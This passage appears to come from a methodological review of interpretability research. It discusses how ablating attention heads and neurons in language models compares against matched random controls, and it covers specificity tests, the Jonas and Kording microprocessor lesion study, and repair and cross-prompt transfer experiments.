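Ablating 128 receiver heads or 128 control heads did not significantly change accuracy. Ablating 512 receiver heads lowered accuracy by 36.4 points, while ablating 512 control heads lowered it by 26.8, so about three quarters of the damage would have occurred without targeting receiver heads. The share was almost the same with 256 heads ablated. Comparing only with the intact model would have overstated the role of the receiver heads about fourfold.

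Bogdan and colleagues report that the difference at 512 heads is significant (p = 0.02). Their test treats the 32 problems as the sample, so it shows that the difference would probably recur on similar problems with the same heads, but not how much another random set would have lowered accuracy. They do not state how many random sets they drew. The low-kurtosis heads used to make up for the shortage of controls add to the uncertainty, because they might be more or less important than randomly chosen heads.

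### A long tail of harmful random sets

Ablating random sets of neurons can have uneven effects, with most sets doing little harm and a few doing a great deal. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) looked for neurons that respond to particular parts of the Python language in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained to write code. For the `for` loop, Wilam compared each neuron's activity at the word "for" in a loop with its activity at the same word in comments, strings and other places. The neuron's score is this difference divided by its usual variation at that kind of position. The top 5 percent of neurons by score, 7,373 in all, form the carrier set.

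Wilam set the carriers to zero for 16 constructs whose grammar determines the next token at some point, and measured the rise in loss at that point. The controls were random sets of 7,373 neurons. The table shows results at three stages of training.

| Training tokens | Median extra damage over the random average (nats) | Constructs above the random average | Constructs above all 320 random sets |
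|---|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion | 0.06 | 12 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| 83.9 billion | 0.25 | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| 2,034 billion | 0.40 | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

The middle columns come from 200 random sets and the last column from 320. For a few constructs, removing the carriers had a very large effect. For `try` statements, the loss started at 0.088 nats, and removing the carriers raised it by 5.95 nats more than removing a random set did on average.

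At the two later stages, a few random sets included neurons that the model depends on heavily. The standard deviation of the damage kept growing as Wilam added draws, so Wilam could not use it as a unit for measuring the effect. Wilam therefore based the main claim on a sign test across the whole group of constructs, which counts how many lie above the random average. A long tail of harmful sets pulls that average above the typical random set, so the test is stricter than a comparison with the typical set would be. But the constructs share many carrier neurons, so 14 results in the same direction are weaker evidence than 14 independent ones.

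Ranks can be used even when the distribution has a long tail. With 320 draws, the lowest possible p-value is 1/321. The correction multiplies this by 16, giving 0.0498, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so every construct whose carriers did more damage than all the random sets passed. For the other six constructs that were above the average at the final stage, at least one random set did as much damage as the carriers.

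Ablating the carriers did more damage than ablating any of the 320 random sets, which also rules out the possibility that one critical neuron caused all the damage. Any particular neuron appears in 5 percent of the random sets, or about 16 of them, so some of those sets should have done as much damage if one neuron were responsible. The test is much weaker against combinations of neurons, because three particular neurons would appear together in only about one set in 8,000.

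Wilam's controls match the carriers only in number, and the two groups may differ in importance. Carriers of the `for` loop appear among neurons that also carry many other constructs at up to five times the rate expected if they were evenly spread. Removing such neurons might harm code prediction in general. The ablation measured loss only at each construct's own positions, so it cannot distinguish general harm from harm specific to loops.

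Wilam also chose carriers with a cruder score, which ignores differences between positions and so picks up neurons that are active mainly because of a token's position in the text. This selection is less accurate by Wilam's own reasoning, but ablating those neurons did more damage at every stage. In the final model, the median excess was 0.73 nats with the cruder score and 0.40 with the better one, so more damage is not evidence that a score has found the right neurons.

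### Which properties the controls matched

None of these five studies matched its random controls on importance. Crosbie and Shutova matched on number and layer, as did Bogdan and colleagues. Wilam matched on number alone. Kadir and Sonntag matched on number and layer, and added controls matched on image attention. Yin and Steinhardt matched their main controls on number, and their exclusion addresses one alternative role for the heads. In an appendix, they also draw random heads from one layer at a time, which tests for depth but does not reproduce the named heads' mix of layers.

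The studies described in earlier sections have similar gaps. Huang matched random controls on layer, the keystone study matched mainly on the number of components, and *Borrowed Geometry* matched on activity and weight size. Gong and colleagues came closest to matching on importance with their 16 random sets, but they measured importance on the target task itself.

| Study | Component | Matched properties | Random draws | Result |
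|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosbie and Shutova | Top 1% and 3% of heads by induction score | Number, layer | 3 | Induction heads did more damage in all 48 comparisons on pattern tasks |
| Yin and Steinhardt | Top 1% to 20% of heads by induction or function-vector score | Number, with leading heads of the rival role excluded from the named set | Not stated in the main text | Above one billion parameters, induction heads did about as much damage as random heads, and function-vector heads did more |
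| Kadir and Sonntag, masking | 12 sets of 100 heads | Number, layer | 20, or 250 for two sets | Seven sets beat all controls, and two passed correction |
| Kadir and Sonntag, masking | The same 12 sets | Number, layer, image attention | 20 | Eight sets beat all controls |
| Kadir and Sonntag, strong steering | The same 12 sets | Number, layer | 20 | No set beat all controls |
| Kadir and Sonntag, strong steering | The same 12 sets | Number, layer, image attention | 20 | Four sets beat all controls, and none could pass correction |
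| Bogdan and colleagues | 256 or 512 receiver heads | Number, layer, with too few controls in some layers at 512 | Not stated | Accuracy of 49% against 53% at 256 heads, and 28% against 37% at 512 |
| Wilam | 7,373 neurons for each of 16 constructs | Number | 200 for averages, 320 for ranks | In the final model, eight constructs beat all controls |

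## From a measured effect to a claim about role

If removing five specific heads harms copying more than removing other heads of equal importance does, then copying depends on those five in a way that general importance does not explain. But the heads could be finding the earlier word, carrying it forward, signalling that the text has begun to repeat, or strengthening an answer that other heads supply. Any of these roles would produce the same gap, so a researcher needs other experiments to choose between them.

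### Transistors that only one game needed

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers already understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. They removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

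Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two of the games. Because some of these removals stopped only one game, a researcher might conclude that the chip contains transistors specialized for Donkey Kong.

Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding binary digits, and none of them is specialised for a game. A game may be the only one of the three that uses a certain operation while it starts up. Jonas and Kording doubt that the pattern would hold for other games.

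A matched comparison would not have prevented the mistake. Suppose a researcher scores each transistor's importance by whether Space Invaders and Pitfall fail without it. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs scores zero. The 1,565 transistors that no game needs also score zero, so they serve as its controls. Removing the Donkey Kong transistor always stops Donkey Kong and removing a control never does, so the difference in effect is as large as it can be. The transistor also passes a test of specificity, because the other two games run normally without it.

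Testing more tasks would help. If the transistor belongs to a circuit for subtraction, any other game that subtracts during startup should also fail without it. Jonas and Kording suggest going further and making the processor repeat a single mathematical operation, so that the behaviour under test depends on one function. Researchers can do something similar with language models by writing prompts that differ only in the operation they request.

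*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* makes a related point with a fable. A neuropsychologist collects computers damaged with a hammer and finds that those with display problems all have damaged video cards. The card is necessary for the display, and it is even correct to call it a display component, but she still doesn't know how the computer works.

### Replies from lesion researchers

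Neuroscientists who study brain damage have long compared its effects on several functions. *Methods matter*, a guide to such experiments, describes a dissociation, in which damage to one area impairs function A but not function B. The evidence is stronger if damage to a second area impairs B but not A. This double dissociation rules out the possibility that A is simply more fragile than B.

*From Action to Cognition* defends lesion studies because they mainly identify the separate parts of a mental function, not specialised areas of the brain. On this view, the chip experiment supports the modest conclusion that Donkey Kong's startup needs something the other two games don't, but it is a mistake to name that something after the game.

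Another reply is that the method suits brains better than chips. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that losing neurons tends to change behaviour slightly, whereas a chip either crashes or runs. Language models are closer to brains in this respect. But graded damage only measures more finely how much a component matters, and the article concedes that lesioning every part of a brain this way would still fail Jonas and Kording's test.

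Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, blame removing one element at a time. They evolved a network of 19 neurons to play Space Invaders. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play. Removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections did almost no harm, but removing only its connection to itself did more harm than removing any other connection.

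Neuron 0 is the output for taking no action, and its connection to itself keeps its activity low. Without that connection, input from another neuron raises neuron 0's activity and the player freezes. Removing that input as well restores normal play. This also weakens double dissociations as evidence, because they still rely on removing one element at a time.

Fakhar and Hilgetag then removed many combinations of elements and calculated each element's Shapley value. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important neuron, and its importance came from its self-connection. But the ranking alone could suggest that neuron 0 chooses good moves. They learned what the neuron does by examining its connections and activity. They acknowledge that a Shapley value measures how much an element contributes, not what it computes. Their method corrects errors in measuring importance, but it would not have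 identified the "Donkey Kong transistors" as parts of an adder.

### Necessary but not specific

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits found for one task are specific to that task. They used five models with up to four billion parameters and six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, predicting a name, questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and two sets of school science questions.

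For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much each component affected the answer and kept the top 10 percent of components. A task's circuit contains the components kept for at least half of the examples. They built some circuits from attention heads and whole MLPs, and others from individual MLP neurons. They also used two gradient-based scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

They then removed each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Their necessity score is

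$$\frac{\text{accuracy without a random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}.$$

Li and Subramani draw the random set from outside the circuit and describe it as having the same number of components and the same mix of heads and MLPs. They measured specificity as the drop in a task's accuracy after removing its own circuit, minus the average drop after removing each of the other five tasks' circuits. The table gives averages over models and tasks, with the specificity gap in percentage points.

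| Circuit | Necessity, zero ablation | Necessity, mean ablation | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLPs passed the necessity test easily, but removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. The neuron circuits were necessary and fairly specific. Mean ablation, which used average activity over altered versions of the task's prompts, led to the same conclusions. For circuits of heads and MLPs, the accuracy drops under the two kinds of ablation correlated at 0.97.

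The necessity scores for the EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLPs have a weakness, because some circuits left too few MLPs to serve as controls. The addition circuit contains about 24 of the 26 MLPs in Gemma 2 2B and all 28 in Llama-3.2-3B. A random set from outside these circuits must consist almost entirely of heads, so part of the measured necessity may reflect a difference between MLPs and heads. Removing nearly every MLP would probably also push most tasks towards their floor, which would shrink the specificity gap.

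A narrower test reduces this second problem. Li and Subramani kept only components that appeared in every example's list, and compared components shared by two tasks against components exclusive to one. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components exclusive to the addition circuit reduced the models' accuracy by 95 percent on addition and by 25 percent on the other tasks. For the other circuits, removing the exclusive components harmed other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task, or more.

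The neuron circuits are more specific, but they describe less of what happens on a single example. Their neurons made up about 4 percent of a typical example's list, compared with 78 to 89 percent for circuits of heads and MLPs. Removing the neuron circuit for name prediction did not change accuracy.

In Gemma 2 2B, removing the 256 learned features shared by most name-prediction prompts left accuracy at 100 percent, while removing each prompt's own top features lowered the correct name's log-probability by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name vary between prompts.

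### Combining specificity with matched controls

Comparing circuits on one task, as Li and Subramani do, can mislead because a circuit that matters more overall can look specific to that task. Comparing tasks for one set of heads, as Quirke's screen does, can also mislead, because a fragile task can make any set look specific to it.

Suppose removing any five heads of a certain importance costs copying 0.8 nats and fact recall 0.4. The named set then harms copying by 0.4 nats more than fact recall, even if it has no special role. The controls reveal this, because they show the same difference. If $D_T$ is damage to the target task and $D_U$ damage to an unrelated one, the better measure is

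$$[D_T(A) - D_U(A)] - [D_T(R) - D_U(R)],$$

where $A$ is the named set and $R$ a matched random set. In this example it is zero.

The unrelated task should not be the one that supplied the importance scores. Matching on those scores makes $D_U(A)$ and $D_U(R)$ roughly equal, so the formula reduces to $D_T(A) - D_T(R)$, which the sweep has already measured, and the unrelated task adds no evidence.

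The outcome measure can also change the result. Removing the main arithmetic head in Qwen2.5-7B lowered performance on arithmetic about three times as much as on the next most affected kind of prompt, as measured by log-probability. But the head was not specific to arithmetic when Quirke let the model write its answers and counted how many went from right to wrong. Removing the head did this to 9.2 percent of arithmetic answers and up to 10 percent of answers to another kind of prompt.

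### Reading information and repairing damage

Quirke separates four kinds of evidence about attention heads: necessity, decodability, same-prompt repair and cross-prompt transfer. The study covers three language models with seven to eight billion parameters and five kinds of simple question, on arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. The ablation screen also included factual questions, giving 18 combinations of model and prompt type, and found a clearly selective set of five heads in 13 of them.

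Information is decodable if a researcher can predict it from a component's activity. Quirke averaged the activity for each kind of question, then assigned each new prompt to the kind with the closest average. With the five chosen heads, this method identified the kind of question correctly 76 to 93 percent of the time. But random heads from the same layers separated the kinds of question at least as well, so decodability does not distinguish the chosen heads from random ones.

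A researcher may also be able to read information from a model that the model doesn't use. Jonas and Kording found five transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none directly controlled it. They suggest that the activity probably reflected differences between stages of the game.

For same-prompt repair, Quirke switches a head off throughout the text, then restores its original output either while the model reads the question or where it gives the answer. The share of damage repaired is

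$$\frac{D_{\text{off}} - D_{\text{restored}}}{D_{\text{off}}}.$$

Restoring a head's output at every position would give a value of 1 for any head, because it undoes the ablation. Restoring it only at the question or only at the answer shows where the output matters. Restoring the main arithmetic head repaired 2 percent of the damage at the question and all of it at the answer. For the leading clock arithmetic head, the figures were 82 percent at the question and 6 percent at the answer.

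### Repair without transfer

The clock-arithmetic head looked like a good candidate for storing the requested operation because the model needed it, the question type could be read from the selected heads, and its output mattered mainly while the model read the question. Cross-prompt transfer tests this directly. The researcher copies the head's activity from one prompt into another that asks for a different operation, then checks whether the model answers using the first prompt's operation.

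For example, the source prompt might ask what time it is three hours after 5 o'clock, and the target prompt what time it is three hours before. If the copied activity means "add", the model should move from 2 towards 8. Quirke uses several controls to test other explanations for such a shift:

- In the same-computation control, both prompts request the same operation in different surface forms. A shift here cannot come from changing the operation.
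- In the same-answer control, the prompts request different operations but have the same answer. A shift here suggests that the patch carries something about the answer or the wider context.
- In the same-prompt control, the target receives its own activity. A shift here means that the procedure itself disturbs the model.
- A random change of the same size shows how much the model reacts to any disturbance.

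Copying the head's activity from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.209 nats. This does not by itself show a successful transfer, because the same-computation control raised it by 1.338 nats without changing the operation. Other answers that fitted the source operation also became more likely, as did distractors with the right format. Quirke concludes that the head's activity carries broad context from the prompt, which is plausible for a first-layer head because it takes its input directly from the words.

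The other heads that passed the repair test fared no better.

| Model and question type | Share of damage repaired at the question | Change in the source answer's log-probability (nats) | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.82 | +1.209 | The control moved more |
| Llama, digits | 1.00 | +0.001 | No effect |
| Llama, comparisons, head in layer 8 | 0.95 | −0.210 | Wrong direction |
| Llama, comparisons, head in layer 6 | 1.04 | −0.015 | Almost no effect |
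| Mistral, dates | 1.02 | +0.001 | No effect |
| Mistral, comparisons | 0.95 | +0.126 | Controls moved comparably |

Quirke also requires the patch to change which answer ranks first. In Qwen, part of one head's activity carried information about which item in a list to choose. Strengthening that signal to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 raised the source answer's log-probability by 0.067, 0.127 and 0.222 nats, but the top answer did not change on any of ten prompts where the model was nearly undecided. Same-answer controls also had comparable effects, so the steady increase did not show that the signal carried the operation.

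### Could the transfer test have succeeded?

A failed transfer is informative only if the method can detect a transferable state. In one positive control, Quirke added a known function vector to Qwen prompts that did not specify a task, and the success rate rose from 26.7 to 80 percent. But the same vector never overrode an explicit instruction to do the opposite, and the head transfers were closer to this second case.

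The other positive control did involve overriding an instruction. Quirke trained a small two-layer transformer to add and subtract single digits, keeping only the last digit of the result. All three training runs reached perfect accuracy, but only one formed a strong, compact representation of the operation in the residual stream. Changing that representation made the model give the other operation's answer 94 percent of the time, up from 4 percent, compared with 33 percent for the strongest random control. The other two runs had no strong representation to find, so they don't test whether the method works.

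Neither control involves moving a head's output to override an instruction in a full-sized language model. Quirke therefore treats the failed transfers as evidence about the tested interventions, and does not conclude that transferable states are absent. The full transfer test covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and question type. It used fixed templates with 25 questions of each type, and many results lack confidence intervals. MLPs, directions in the residual stream and larger groups of heads could still carry the operation.

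Quirke also tested whether such a state appears when Qwen has to combine operations, as in $(a \pm b) \times c$. Quirke found a direction that clearly separated addition from subtraction inside the brackets and added it while the model wrote its answer. In each direction, none of the 32 trials produced the answer for the other operation. The upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval was 10.9 percent, below the 30 percent Quirke had set in advance as a meaningful effect. The result was the same for $(a \pm b) + c$. However, the intervention barely affected the model in one direction of the multiplication test, and no positive control showed that a change at that layer could make the model switch operations. An attempt to repeat the experiment in Llama failed before the intervention, so it provides no evidence either way.

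Transfer tests whether a component carries a reusable instruction or result, and a component can take part in a computation without carrying either. So even a definite failure to transfer would not show that a head has no role in the operation. For example, a transistor in an adder takes part in addition, but copying its state into another calculation would not make the chip add.

### Which experiment supports which claim

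A researcher who wants to claim more than necessity needs to add an experiment that tests the further claim, with its own control.

| Claim about the named set | Added experiment | Control |
|---|---|---|
| It is specific to the behaviour | Ablate it on unrelated tasks that played no part in matching | Matched random sets on the same tasks |
| It is sufficient for the behaviour | Keep it and ablate everything else | Keep equally important random sets instead |
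| The model needs it at a certain point in the text | Restore its output only there | Restore it at other positions |
| It carries a particular operation or piece of information | Copy its activity into a prompt that asks for something else | Same computation, same answer, same prompt and a random change of equal size |

Whether a test can show that a component is specific to one task depends on the comparison tasks. The most useful ones share with the target task a function that the component might perform instead of the proposed one. For a head that supposedly adds clock times, these include other questions about time and other kinds of addition. If the only comparison task is recalling capital cities, the head might still handle time in general or addition in general.

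Keeping only the named set shows whether it can support the behaviour without the information that the ablation removed. Like any circuit score, the result depends on the replacement values. The researcher also has to test prompts unlike those used to find the set, because Drori's pruned circuits performed well on a nonsensical task that the full model had never learned.

These claims cannot be ranked so that each one implies those below it. Either of two backup heads may be sufficient for a behaviour even though neither is necessary. The visual heads with the highest necessity score steered their model no better than random heads did. A transfer can also succeed through a route that the model does not normally use, as Quirke notes from earlier research. To claim that a model uses a head to carry an operation, a researcher therefore needs both a transfer that beats its controls and evidence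 that the unmodified model depends on the head.
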